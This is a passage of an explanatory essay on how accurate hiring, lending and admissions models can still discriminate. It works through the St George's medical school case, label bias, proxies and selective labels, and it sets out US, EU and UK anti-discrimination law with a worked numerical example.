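# When accurate prediction and nondiscrimination law conflict in AI decisions on hiring, credit and admissions

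## How a model can be accurate and still discriminate

Employers, lenders and universities use statistical models to help decide whom to interview, lend to or admit. Developers build these models from records of past applicants. Each record pairs facts about a person, such as schooling or income, with a label. The label is the recorded outcome the model has to predict, such as "hired", "rated good" or "repaid". The model picks up whatever patterns link the facts to the labels and applies them to new applicants.

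Anti-discrimination law limits how these decisions may affect people of different races and sexes, and a model can conflict with those limits even when it predicts its label very well. People who work on the problem disagree about the remedy. Some would keep the more accurate model. Others would look for an equally accurate model with less disparity, or correct the labels or the scores. Still others think the question is one of policy, which no adjustment to a model can settle. Much of the disagreement is about what the labels record, a problem that a London medical school encountered more than forty years ago.

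### The St George's program

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, vice-dean of St George's Hospital Medical School, began writing a program to do the first screening of written applications. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Franglen studied how the school's assessors, including himself, screened applicants, and then wrote rules to mimic them. He wanted to save time and hoped a program would be more consistent than tired colleagues. In 1979 both the program and the human assessors screened the school's applicants. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

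That sift eliminated most applicants. *A Blot on the Profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, reports about 12 applicants for each of 150 places. About a quarter of applicants got an interview, and roughly 70% of those interviewed got an offer. The editorial also reports that in Franglen's testing, the program's scores had a correlation of 90–95% with the selection panel's gradings. IEEE Spectrum describes the same figure as agreement in 90 to 95% of cases, which is a different quantity, since two sets of scores can correlate closely and still lead to different decisions for many applicants. The school's administrators took the figure as proof that the program could replace the human assessors.

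Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, came across the program in use in November 1986. According to *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020), he asked the administrator at the screen to enter an applicant as male and Caucasian, and the score was 19. When the same applicant was entered as female and non-Caucasian, the score was 37. Lower scores were better, so the first version of the applicant would get an interview and the second would not. The 18-point gap happens to equal the sum of the two penalties that IEEE Spectrum reports, 15 points for a non-European name and an average of 3 for being a woman, although the magazine describes these points as deducted rather than added.

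Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which then enforced Britain's Race Relations Act. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. According to Lowry and Macpherson's account of the findings, as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The national application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. The commission chose not to serve a formal nondiscrimination notice, and the school offered places to three people it had rejected.

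When an internal review noticed the weight on names and birthplaces, Franglen replied that the rules came from data on past admissions and would make only a marginal difference. Sixty applicants is 3% of 2,000, but it is equivalent to about one in eight of the roughly 500 interviews that the editorial's figures imply.

The first half of the defence was true. Lowry and Macpherson stressed that the program only reflected bias already in the system. It therefore agreed with the panel so often partly because it reproduced the panel's discrimination. If Franglen had left out the penalties, the program would have treated applicants more fairly but predicted the panel's decisions less accurately.

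Nobody could have spotted the discrimination from the make-up of the student body. About 12% of St George's students had non-European names, against 5% at Westminster Medical School, so St George's looked better than many of its rivals. Outsiders could not work out acceptance rates without knowing who had applied, and the commission recommended that the national form start asking about racial origin.

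### Where the disparity comes in

Franglen's test compared the program's output with the panel's gradings, so it measured how often the program agreed with the recorded labels. This is measured accuracy. A medical school presumably cares whether an applicant would make a good student and doctor. True accuracy is how often a model is right about that underlying quality, and St George's never measured it. Label bias is a systematic gap, differing by group, between a label and the quality it stands for. Where there is label bias, measured accuracy and true accuracy differ.

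*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), the early legal account of this problem, traces how the choice of a target and the training data can produce disparity without anyone intending it. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015) presented the argument to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, a year before the article appeared in print. The testimony goes through the building of a model stage by stage.

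Discrimination can start with the choice of what a model should predict, before any data comes in. An employer who wants "good" employees has to define "good" as something a computer can measure, such as sales, length of stay or a manager's score. Reasonable people will choose different measures, and some can harm a given group more than others. Barocas and Selbst concluded that developers have to consider disparities when they define the target, because the disparities may be impossible to avoid later.

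A model can learn to discriminate from its training examples. If an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically black colleges, a model trained on those decisions may learn to reject them too. If managers have scored disabled workers below others who performed no better, a model trained on those scores will treat them as correct because it has no other measure of the workers' performance.

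Deleting race and sex from the data does not stop a model from discriminating, because other inputs can act as proxies. A proxy is a permitted input that carries information about a protected trait (one, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination). The testimony's example is Evolv, a company that sold employers a tool for predicting which workers would quit. Evolv found that the distance between home and workplace was one of the best predictors, but it dropped the variable because it knew that distance can track race closely in segregated cities. Other firms kept it. Barocas and Selbst admitted that they had no rule to offer, since there is no obvious way to decide how strongly an input must correlate with race before it becomes suspect, or how useful it must be to justify keeping it.

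A model can also work less well for one group when every label is correct, because its inputs are too coarse. The reputation of an applicant's university is easy to look up and may sort most applicants reasonably well. But a model that relies on it will miss capable people who went elsewhere, and if members of some group attend famous universities less often, those errors will fall disproportionately on them. An overall accuracy figure doesn't show this disparity because it averages over all applicants.

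The last difficulty is that the records leave people out. A lender learns whether a loan was repaid only if it made the loan, and an employer sees the work only of those it hired. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that exist only for the people who were accepted. According to the testimony, an employer that has turned away most members of a group will also have few examples from which a model could learn what success looks like in that group. If successful older workers tend to have different credentials from successful younger ones, and the records include only a few of the older workers, the model will mostly learn to favor the credentials of the young. Selective labels also make a bad model harder to correct, because there is no record of how the good applicants it rejected would have performed.

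### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law recognizes two main kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment is treating people differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact is unjustified harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face. European law has a similar concept called indirect discrimination. *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* (Barocas, 2019), a set of lecture slides, describes disparate treatment as "formal" or "intentional" and disparate impact as "unjustified" or "avoidable".

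In American terms, St George's would be a case of disparate treatment, because the program scored applicants on their sex and inferred race. If Franglen had removed both and fitted the remaining inputs, such as the applicant's school and hobbies, to the same panel decisions, some of the old penalty might have returned through inputs that were proxies for sex or race. That would be a case of disparate impact, which is more common with modern models because their developers generally know not to enter race directly.

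Which statute applies depends on the sector. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*, a chapter in a textbook on fairness and machine learning, lists the main ones. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers employers. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 covers lenders, and its protected traits include marital status and receipt of public assistance. For universities that take federal money, Title VI of the 1964 act covers race discrimination and Title IX of a 1972 act covers sex discrimination.

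Under Title VII, as elaborated by the courts, a disparate impact claim over hiring has three steps. The plaintiff first shows that a practice falls disproportionately on a protected group. A common measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is evidence of disparate impact. The employer may then defend the practice by showing that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by proving that a less discriminatory alternative exists, meaning another practice that serves the same need with less disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt it. This framework is under political attack. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger,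 2026) reported a June 2026 Justice Department opinion against the EEOC's guidelines. The opinion would also make business necessity far easier to show.

Accuracy matters most legally at the business necessity step, where an employer typically defends a test by validation, which means showing with evidence that the test relates to job performance. Under the EEOC's guidelines, Barocas and Selbst explained, an employer can validate a model that predicts performance by showing a statistically significant correlation between the model's results and important elements of the work. But if the work is measured by biased ratings, the model's results will correlate well with those ratings. Because there are no unbiased records for comparison, they wrote, "standard tests of validity will report good performance."

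In principle, a plaintiff could answer that the same model with its faults repaired is a less discriminatory alternative. Such alternatives may well exist, because many models can have about the same accuracy and still treat individuals and groups differently, which researchers call model multiplicity. Barocas and Selbst doubted that the argument would succeed in court. The plaintiff may be able to show the disparity but not what in the data caused it. An employer that bought the software from a vendor may be unable to change it, and can hardly be said to refuse to adopt the alternative.

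### Three kinds of label

How much an accuracy figure is worth depends on what sort of thing the label is. It helps to separate three sorts.

- **A past human decision**, such as "admitted" or "hired". A model that predicts it well is a good imitation of the people who decided.
- **A flawed measure of a real quality**, such as a supervisor's rating. There is such a thing as doing the job well, and the rating is an attempt to capture it, with errors that may fall more heavily on one group.
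- **A real outcome shaped by past inequality**, such as default on a loan. The borrower did stop paying, whatever anyone thought of them.

When a model's target is past decisions or a flawed measure, its accuracy may be partly illusory. The St George's program is the clearest case, since its target was the panel's own judgement. Ratings are harder to assess because they presumably reflect both performance and prejudice, in proportions that vary between workplaces. One therefore cannot say in advance how well a model that predicts ratings also predicts performance.

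Default is different because accuracy and equal selection can really conflict. The textbook chapter describes how American banks, with some direction from federal regulators, once limited mortgages and other credit in certain neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. The banks cited risk, and the effect was discrimination against Black communities. A family that could not buy a house in 1950 had no house to pass on, and a grandchild without savings may be more likely to miss payments after losing a job. If so, the two groups differ in their base rates, the share of each group that has the outcome being predicted. A lender that foresaw every default and approved everyone who would repay would approve each group at its repayment rate. With repayment rates of 80% and 60%, the impact ratio would be 0.75 even if the data had no errors, and better prediction would not remove the gap.

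Barocas and Selbst made a similar distinction in the testimony between models that are "not good enough" because their data is faulty and models that are "too good" because they pick up real differences between groups. They thought disparate impact law handled the "too good" models badly, since an accurate model of a legitimately job-related trait will probably pass validation.

A performance rating can be accurate and also be a product of discrimination. In a footnote, Barocas and Selbst describe a workplace that is hostile to some of its employees but where the formal assessments are honest. Those employees may get low ratings because the hostility has made their work worse. Their ratings may not predict how they would do under a better manager.

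### A worked example

An invented example shows the difference between the two kinds of accuracy. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and 500 in each group would do the job well. Raters recognise all 500 good applicants in A but wrongly mark down 150 (30%) of those in B, so 50% of A and 35% of B receive positive labels. A model that reproduces these labels would repeat the raters' mistakes, while one that tracks true quality would rate 50% of each group as good.

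| | Reproduces the labels | Tracks true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted from A | 500 | 500 |
| Accepted from B | 350 | 500 |
| Measured accuracy | 100% | 92.5% |
| True accuracy | 92.5% | 100% |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 1.0 |

The 92.5% appears twice because the same 150 of the 2,000 people account for the gap both times. An employer that checks the two models against its records will prefer the one that reproduces the labels, because it scores seven and a half points higher, even though it is worse at finding good workers and fails the four-fifths rule. Accuracy and equal treatment only appear to conflict in this example.

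Overall accuracy becomes less informative about discrimination as the affected group gets smaller. If B had only 200 applicants, with the same share of good applicants and the same rate of mislabeling, the raters would have mislabeled 30 of the 1,200 applicants. The model that copies their labels would classify 97.5% of applicants correctly, but its impact ratio would still be 0.70.

The example assumes that the model's inputs reveal the raters' mistakes, so that it can copy them. Suppose instead that the raters had marked down good applicants from B at random, and that the model's inputs showed true quality clearly but contained no information about group, direct or by proxy. The model could not distinguish good applicants in B from those in A, so it would give both an 85% chance of a positive label, and the disparity would vanish. If a proxy that fully reveals the group were added, the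 estimates would split into 100% for good applicants in A and 70% for good applicants in B. An employer that accepts everyone above 50% would still take all 1,000 good applicants, but one that has 500 places and fills them from the top would take nobody from B.

In a second version of the example, the raters made no mistakes, and B really has only 350 good applicants, perhaps because its members had less access to training. The labels, measured accuracies and impact ratios are the same as before. But the model that reproduces the labels is now right about everyone, while a model that accepts 500 people from each group accepts 150 from B who would not do the job well, so its true accuracy is 92.5%. This time the employer has to choose between accuracy and equal selection rates.

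An employer cannot tell from the labels alone which of the two situations it is in. To find out, it would need a measure of quality that the raters did not influence, or it would have to hire some of the applicants its model rejects and see how they perform.

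## What United States law asks of an accurate predictor

An employer that cannot tell whether its labels are biased may still have to defend its model in court, where the result can depend on who has to prove what. American law recognises two main kinds of discrimination case. In a disparate impact case, the employer's defence is mostly to show that the model accurately predicts something the job requires, whereas accuracy is almost never a defence in a disparate treatment case. Judges developed most of these rules in employment cases, and the law of credit, housing and admissions borrowed from them to different degrees.

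### Job-relatedness

Duke Power, a North Carolina utility, reserved its skilled jobs for white workers until 1965. When it began letting Black workers transfer, it required a high school diploma or national median scores on two general tests. White workers met these requirements far more often. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate, and the company even paid two-thirds of the tuition for employees who wanted to finish high school.

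In *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously against the company. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that an employer has to show a "manifest relationship" between a requirement and the job, and that good intentions do not excuse a test that lacks one. Duke Power had no evidence of such a relationship. A vice president testified that the company had expected its requirements to improve the workforce in general, but employees who had never met those requirements were doing their jobs satisfactorily and being promoted.

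Burger asked for roughly what we would call predictive accuracy. An employer may rely on a test that is "demonstrably a reasonable measure of job performance", and he stressed that Congress had not told employers to prefer less qualified people. But the test has to measure "the person for the job, and not the person in the abstract." A model that predicts general ability very well would not meet that standard without evidence that the job requires that ability. A model that predicts a selection panel's decisions, as the St George's program did, would presumably not meet it either, unless the employer could show that the panel picked people who performed well.

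*Griggs* helps plaintiffs much less when the groups do differ in job performance. Burger linked Black applicants' test scores to the inferior education they had received in North Carolina's segregated schools. But he also wrote that Title VII does not require an employer to hire someone simply because that person had suffered discrimination. If Duke Power had proved that its tests predicted job performance, the history of the schools would probably not have made the tests unlawful.

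### Rankings as labels

Albemarle Paper, the defendant in the next major case, did have a validation study. It ran a mill in Roanoke Rapids, North Carolina, with about 650 workers, and had reserved its skilled jobs for whites until 1964. After that, Black workers could transfer if they passed the Beta, a test of nonverbal intelligence, and the Wonderlic, a short verbal test that Duke Power had also used. Few passed. The company had introduced the Wonderlic in 1963 without checking whether it predicted job performance at the mill, and some white employees already in senior jobs could not pass either.

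Four months before the trial, the company hired an industrial psychologist, who spent half a day at the plant and designed a study for plant officials to carry out. They collected test scores from 105 employees, only four of them Black, in ten groups of jobs. Two supervisors, who did not know the scores, ranked each employee against the others in the group, and the psychologist calculated how closely the scores and rankings agreed. The correlation was statistically significant in three groups for the Beta and in seven groups for at least one form of the Wonderlic. The trial court accepted this as proof that the tests were job related.

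In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected the study, partly because of the rankings. Officials had asked the supervisors to decide who "did a better job", regardless of which job each person was doing. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that nobody could know what criteria the supervisors had used, or whether any two had used the same ones. A match between test scores and these rankings therefore could not show that the tests measured an ability the company legitimately needed.

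Stewart found other faults that would worry anyone evaluating a statistical model. The results were erratic, and in one group of six workers, one form of the Wonderlic correlated perfectly with the rankings while the other, supposedly interchangeable form correlated negatively. The study covered mostly senior jobs, although the company used the tests to decide who could enter the skilled lines. Nearly everyone in the study was white and experienced, whereas the applicants taking the tests were younger, mostly inexperienced and often not white.

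Stewart found that the supervisors' rankings had no clear meaning, so the employer, which had to prove job-relatedness, lost. He did not find that the supervisors were prejudiced. A company that gave its supervisors a careful form and clear instructions would be in a much better position, even if their ratings were biased.

Label bias appears in a footnote in *Albemarle*, where Stewart quoted the EEOC guidelines then in force. The agency had warned employers to examine supervisors' ratings for bias and noted that minority workers could receive unfairly low ratings even from unprejudiced supervisors, for example because the workers were new and had had less time to learn the job. *Albemarle* therefore gives plaintiffs good authority for questioning a label but gives employers very little guidance on how to prove that a label is sound.

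### Burdens of proof

Stewart's opinion also set out the three steps of a disparate impact case. Over the next sixteen years the justices, and eventually Congress, argued about how much the employer had to show at the second step, the business necessity defence.

In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), the Supreme Court held that plaintiffs can bring disparate impact claims against subjective decisions as well as tests. Clara Watson, a Black employee of a Texas bank, had applied for four supervisory positions. The bank had no formal criteria, and white supervisors gave all four jobs to white applicants. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor reasoned that if plaintiffs could challenge only tests, an employer could protect a discriminatory test by adding a brief interview and saying that the test was no longer decisive. Her reasoning should also apply to an employer that has a recruiter review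 its model's recommendations before acting on them.

The ruling has a second consequence for models because many training labels come from this sort of discretion. An employer that trains a model on its managers' past promotion decisions is copying a practice that plaintiffs could have challenged directly.

The justices in *Watson* disagreed about what an employer should have to prove. O'Connor and three colleagues feared that employers would quietly adopt quotas to balance their statistics, so they would have required an employer only to produce some evidence of a business reason, which the plaintiff would then have to rebut. They also thought an employer could defend even a standardized test without a formal validation study. Justice Harry Blackmun and two others replied that a plaintiff in a disparate impact case has already used statistics to establish the harm, so the employer should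 have to prove that the harm is justified. They would have accepted several kinds of proof, including expert testimony and a record of past success with the practice.

O'Connor's position won a majority the next year in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about Alaskan salmon canneries. As Education Week (1989) reported, Justice Byron White admitted that earlier rulings could be read as making the employer persuade the court, but wrote that this job "must remain with the plaintiff". The Supreme Court also tightened the third step by requiring an alternative to be equally effective for the employer, taking into account its cost and other burdens.

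Congress reversed much of this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. One of the act's stated purposes (reproduced in Open Casebook) was to codify "business necessity" and "job related" as the Court had explained them before *Wards Cove*. The employer must now "demonstrate" its defence, which means it must both produce the evidence and persuade the court. The act refers courts to the law on alternatives as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the *Wards Cove* decision. This leaves some doubt about whether cost counts, because O'Connor's opinion in *Watson*, a year before *Wards Cove*, had also treated cost as relevant.

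Plaintiffs normally have to identify the particular practice that causes the disparity, but if they show that the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, the court may treat the whole process as one practice. Plaintiffs challenging a model with hundreds of interacting inputs would probably rely on this exception.

The burden of persuasion can decide a case about doubtful labels. If the evidence that a company's ratings reflect performance is evenly balanced, the company loses at the second step under the 1991 act, though it would have won under *Wards Cove*. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), would require even less of the employer, only that a practice rationally serve a valid business purpose. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell pointed out that this opinion does not amend Title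 VII or bind the courts.

### Validation under the 1978 guidelines

Courts decide individual cases, so employers wanted to know in advance what evidence would be enough. Four federal agencies tried to tell them in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), now in the Code of Federal Regulations. The EEOC plans to rescind its version. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026, and the rescission would not affect how other agencies use their versions.

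Under the guidelines, an employer has to validate a procedure only if it has an adverse impact, which is the agencies' term for the disparity a plaintiff shows at the first step. The agencies usually identify adverse impact by the four-fifths rule, but they can still find it at a ratio above 0.8 if the difference is both statistically and practically significant, and they may not find it at a ratio below 0.8 if the numbers are small and the difference could be chance.

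The agencies also said that they would usually not challenge individual stages of a hiring process if the final numbers, the "bottom line", were balanced. This was only an enforcement policy, and in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result does not defeat a claim by people excluded at a discriminatory stage. An employer therefore cannot count on later stages to make up for a biased screening model.

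The guidelines accept three kinds of validation:

- **Criterion-related validation** uses data to show that scores predict, or correlate significantly with, important elements of job performance. The performance measure is called the criterion, and for a predictive model it will often be the label.
- **Content validation** shows that a test is a representative sample of the work, as a typing test might be for a typist.
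- **Construct validation** shows that a test measures a characteristic that is important for doing the job well.

Employers that use predictive models will usually need criterion-related validation. They cannot use content validation for procedures that claim to measure traits such as intelligence, judgment or leadership, and a model trained on hundreds of facts about past employees is rarely a sample of the work itself.

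Criterion-related validation usually requires statistical significance at the 0.05 level, meaning that chance alone would produce a relationship that strong no more than one time in twenty. This threshold is much harder to meet in a study of eight workers than in a large company. With 10,000 employees, a correlation of about 0.02 is significant, even though it accounts for only 0.04% of the variation in performance. The agencies set no minimum correlation, but they anticipated this problem and promised close review of any procedure that combines a large sample, a low correlation and a large adverse impact.

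The Uniform Guidelines also address overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training data. They caution employers against relying on statistical weights that are optimal for one sample, since some of the apparent accuracy will be luck, and recommend cross-validation, which means testing the weights on other data. Modern developers do this routinely. It protects against chance error but not label bias, because the test records contain the same bias as the training records.

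Under the guidelines, employers should consider possible bias in the performance measure itself, both when they choose it and when they apply it. They should develop rating methods and instructions for raters carefully, and examine every criterion for anything that would unfairly change a group's scores. The guidelines treat bias as a particular concern when measured performance differs significantly between groups, which is when a model trained on the ratings will produce a disparity. But they give no test for whether such a difference reflects bias or a real difference in performance. An employer that documents a careful rating process has probably done most of what the agencies ask.

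Large employers may also have to conduct a fairness study. Under the guidelines, a procedure may be unfair if one group scores lower on it and the difference is not reflected in job performance. This check is sensible when the employer measures performance well, but if the same biased ratings serve as the measure, the group with lower scores will also have lower ratings, and the study will show no unfairness.

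The guidelines do not require employers to hire anyone just to make a validation or fairness study possible. An employer may therefore validate a model entirely on selective labels, without gathering the evidence that would expose the problem. An employer that buys a model from a vendor remains responsible for compliance and cannot substitute the vendor's reputation or promotional material for evidence.

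Under a further rule, evidence that is good enough to support an employer's use of a pass mark may not be good enough to support ranking applicants by score and hiring from the top, if ranking has the greater adverse impact. This could matter a great deal for models, because a small bias in the scores may have no effect on who passes a low cutoff but can exclude a whole group when places are scarce.

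### Accurate tables and unlawful pensions

Validation is a defence for rules that are neutral on their face, but under the Uniform Guidelines it does not excuse disparate treatment. An employer may not impose even a validated test on one racial group if it has not held other groups to the same standard. Four months before the agencies issued the Guidelines, the Supreme Court ruled against an employer even though its prediction was accurate.

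The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power required women to contribute 14.84% more than men from their wages for the same monthly pension, because women live longer on average and so collect more payments. Both sides accepted this difference in lifespan, which mortality tables and the department's own experience supported. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the department had discriminated because of sex. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that Title VII protects individuals, and that a true generalization about women does not justify charging more to a woman it does not fit. Many women die younger than the average man, and the department had charged them extra for payments they would never receive. Stevens also rejected the argument that the higher charge was lawful because it reflected a real cost, since Title VII contains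 no such defence.

*Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983) applied the rule to benefits. Arizona offered state employees a retirement savings plan and a choice of insurance companies. Every company that offered a monthly annuity paid women less than men who had saved the same amount. The Court held that this was unlawful whether or not the insurers' mortality tables were accurate, and that the state was responsible even though private insurers had set the terms.

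These two cases are the strongest authorities against treating accuracy as a complete defence. Neither involved anything like label bias, since a date of death is about as reliable as a recorded outcome can be. Removing sex from a model for pricing annuities would have made it measurably less accurate, and the Court required employers to accept that loss.

*Manhart* and *Norris* concern disparate treatment, so their reasoning does not apply to every model with unequal results. If the department had set contributions by blood pressure and smoking, and women had ended up paying more, the plaintiffs would have needed a disparate impact claim, and the forecast's accuracy would have helped the department. In *Manhart*, the department's side suggested that equal contributions would have a disparate impact on men, who would get less back on average. Stevens answered in a footnote that even a completely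 neutral practice will affect some group more than another, and that *Griggs* does not make every such effect unlawful.

The two cases also leave open what should happen when a model has no field for sex but reconstructs it from proxies. A plaintiff alleging disparate treatment would probably have to show that the employer chose the proxies because of what they revealed about sex. The concern for individuals also limits what employers and universities can do to reduce a disparity. The clearest examples are the 1991 act's ban on adjusting test scores by race or sex, *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) and the 2023 ruling against Harvard's admissions program.

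### Credit and housing

Lending law took its disparate impact rule from employment law, but the rule has a weaker legal basis in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not mention discriminatory effects. In 1977 the Federal Reserve Board added a footnote to Regulation B, the rules that implement the act, stating that Congress intended an "effects test" like the one in *Griggs* and *Albemarle* to apply to decisions about creditworthiness. The Board based this on the legislative history. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the act supports disparate impact claims, and in November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which had taken over the regulation, moved to remove the test.

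The official commentary on Regulation B later illustrated the test with a lender that requires a minimum income for an overdraft line of credit, which might exclude more women and minority applicants. The requirement would likely be permissible if the lender could show a demonstrable relationship between income and creditworthiness for that amount of credit. Accurately predicting repayment was therefore close to a sufficient defence, but a plaintiff could overcome it by proving that the lender could reasonably meet the same need just as well by means with less disparate impact.

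Regulation B also had its own standard for statistical scoring. To qualify as "demonstrably and statistically sound", a scoring system had to draw on data about creditworthy and noncreditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period. The lender had to develop and validate the system by accepted statistical methods, and revalidate it periodically to maintain its predictive ability. Lenders could use systems that fell short of this standard, but those systems could not give points for age.

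Age is a protected trait in lending, but Congress made an unusual choice to let accuracy justify its use. A sound system could use an applicant's age as a predictor as long as it did not count being 62 or older against anyone. Congress gave no similar permission for race or sex, however well they might predict repayment. The definition of a sound system also covered only statistical method, so a lender could meet it without asking whether its past decisions had determined whose repayment it observed, or whether past discrimination had affected anyone's ability to repay.

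Mortgage lenders are also subject to the Fair Housing Act of 1968. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the act allows disparate impact claims. A nonprofit had accused the department of approving too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion set limits on such claims. Plaintiffs cannot rely on a statistical disparity alone but must point to a policy that causes it, a requirement Kennedy called "robust causality". Courts must let defendants explain the valid interest a policy serves, and should strike down only "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers", a phrase he took from *Griggs*. On remand, the trial court found that the nonprofit had not proved even its initial case.

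Plaintiffs could find the causation requirement easier to meet when challenging a scoring model than when challenging a housing agency's many separate decisions, because the model is a definite policy and anyone with access to it can test its effects. But a lender might argue that its model only reflects differences in income and credit history that the lender did not create. Kennedy was plainly worried about holding defendants liable for disparities of that kind. Under his opinion, a model that accurately predicts default would be hard to challenge unless the plaintiffs offered a specific alternative.

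### Admissions

A rejected university applicant has much less legal recourse. Federal agencies long had regulations under Title VI that barred practices with discriminatory effects as well as deliberate race discrimination. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a challenge to Alabama's policy of giving its driver's license test only in English, the Supreme Court held that Title VI itself prohibits only intentional discrimination. The Court assumed that the regulations on effects were valid but held, by five votes to four, that private individuals cannot sue to enforce them.

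That left enforcement to the agencies, which can investigate a university and threaten its funding. The Education Department then gave up this role too. ABC News reported in July, in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), that the department would now treat policies that disproportionately harm one group of students as discriminatory only if the discrimination was intentional.

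An American applicant could still sue over a program like the one at St George's, because that program scored people on their inferred race. But if a university's model disadvantaged a group only through proxies, a private plaintiff without evidence of intent would have no claim under Title VI, so the university would not have to show that its model predicts success as a student.

### The three steps applied to a biased model

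The invented example of groups A and B shows where biased labels would matter in an employment case. Suppose the employer uses the model that reproduces the raters' mistakes. It accepts 500 of 1,000 applicants from A and 350 of 1,000 from B, and rejected applicants from B sue under Title VII.

The plaintiffs should have little trouble with the first step. The impact ratio is 0.70, and the 15-point gap in selection rates is nearly seven times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. (If the model had accepted 10 of 20 applicants in A and 7 of 20 in B, the ratio would be the same, but chance could easily explain it.) The plaintiffs do not have to explain why the model accepts applicants from B at a lower rate, so they need not prove label bias at this stage. The employer may still raise the labels by arguing that the comparison should cover only qualified applicants. The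 majority in *Wards Cove* required comparisons with the qualified population, and the 1991 act did not change that part of the ruling. If "qualified" means having a positive label, the model accepts 500 of 500 in A and 350 of 350 in B, and the disparity disappears. The plaintiffs would then have to persuade the court that this definition assumes the labels are right.

At the second step, the employer presents its validation study. The model's output matches the ratings exactly, so the correlation is 1.00. The plaintiffs can challenge the ratings under *Albemarle*, and they may well win if the raters had only vague instructions. If the raters used a detailed form based on a proper job analysis, the court will probably accept the study.

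Better labels would not necessarily change the outcome of this step. Even with a perfect measure of quality, the biased model's correlation with that measure would be 0.86, because everyone it accepts can do the job and its only mistakes are the 150 good applicants it rejects from B. That is far more than the employer needs to show that the model is job related. The perfect measure would matter in a fairness study, which would show that B scores lower than A but performs just as well. If the study used the biased ratings instead, B's lower scores would appear to match lower performance.

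At the third step the plaintiffs propose the model that tracks true quality, which has an impact ratio of 1.0. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer should prefer the procedure with less adverse impact when two are "substantially equally valid". The proposed model has a correlation of 0.86 with the ratings, compared with 1.00 for the employer's model, so the employer will argue that it is less valid. But the proposed model has a correlation of 1.00 with true quality, compared with 0.86 for the employer's. The plaintiffs have the burden of proof at this step, so they need an independent measure of quality. The guidelines do not require the employer to hire rejected applicants to create one.

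If the raters were right and B has only 350 good applicants, the employer ought to win at the third step, because under the plaintiffs' alternative it would hire 150 people who cannot do the job. But a court that sees only the ratings cannot tell this case from the first one, so it will have to decide both the same way. Doubt about the ratings hurts the employer at the second step, where the employer has to prove that the model is job related, and hurts the plaintiffs at the third.

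## What European and British law ask of an accurate predictor

American plaintiffs who propose a less discriminatory alternative have to prove that it would serve the employer's needs. In Europe and Britain, much of that burden would fall on the employer. Once rejected applicants show that a model puts their group at a particular disadvantage, the employer has to justify using it, partly by showing that a less harmful method would not have met its needs.

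EU directives prohibit discrimination at work based on sex, race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, but in lending they cover only race and sex. Britain's Equality Act 2010 covers work, services and education, and protects nine traits. Both systems distinguish direct from indirect discrimination.

### Direct discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait. It resembles disparate treatment, but *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2024) argues that the British version is wider. Motive is irrelevant, and courts treat an exact proxy as if it were the trait itself. Pregnancy is one example, and the state retirement age was another when it differed for men and women. A developer who deletes sex from the data but keeps such a proxy can still face a direct discrimination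 claim. A postcode corresponds to race much more loosely, so a claim about postcodes would normally be for indirect discrimination.

British law has no general justification for direct discrimination, except on grounds of age, so accuracy is generally no defence even where the groups differ in risk, ability or merit. Parliament has instead written specific exceptions. Lenders and insurers may use age to price risk, and some insurance decisions may depend on sex or pregnancy if the decisions are reasonable and supported by reliable actuarial data.

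The EU once had a broader exception for insurance. A 2004 directive required that sex not affect insurance premiums and benefits, but Article 5(2) allowed member states to opt out. The opt-out applied only where "relevant and accurate" data showed sex to be a determining factor, according to *CJEU - C 236/09*, a case summary by FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency. The consumer organisation Test-Achats and two individuals challenged Belgium's use of it. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in its *Judgment of the Court* (2011) that Article 5(2) would become invalid after a transitional period ending on 21 December 2012.

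The court found nothing wrong with the insurers' statistics. The law firm Thompsons explains in *Association belge des Consommateurs Test-Achats ASBL and ors v Conseil des Ministres* that the judges relied on the directive's own rule that sex must not affect premiums, and concluded from it that men and women were in comparable situations. An exception with no end date could defeat the directive's purpose.

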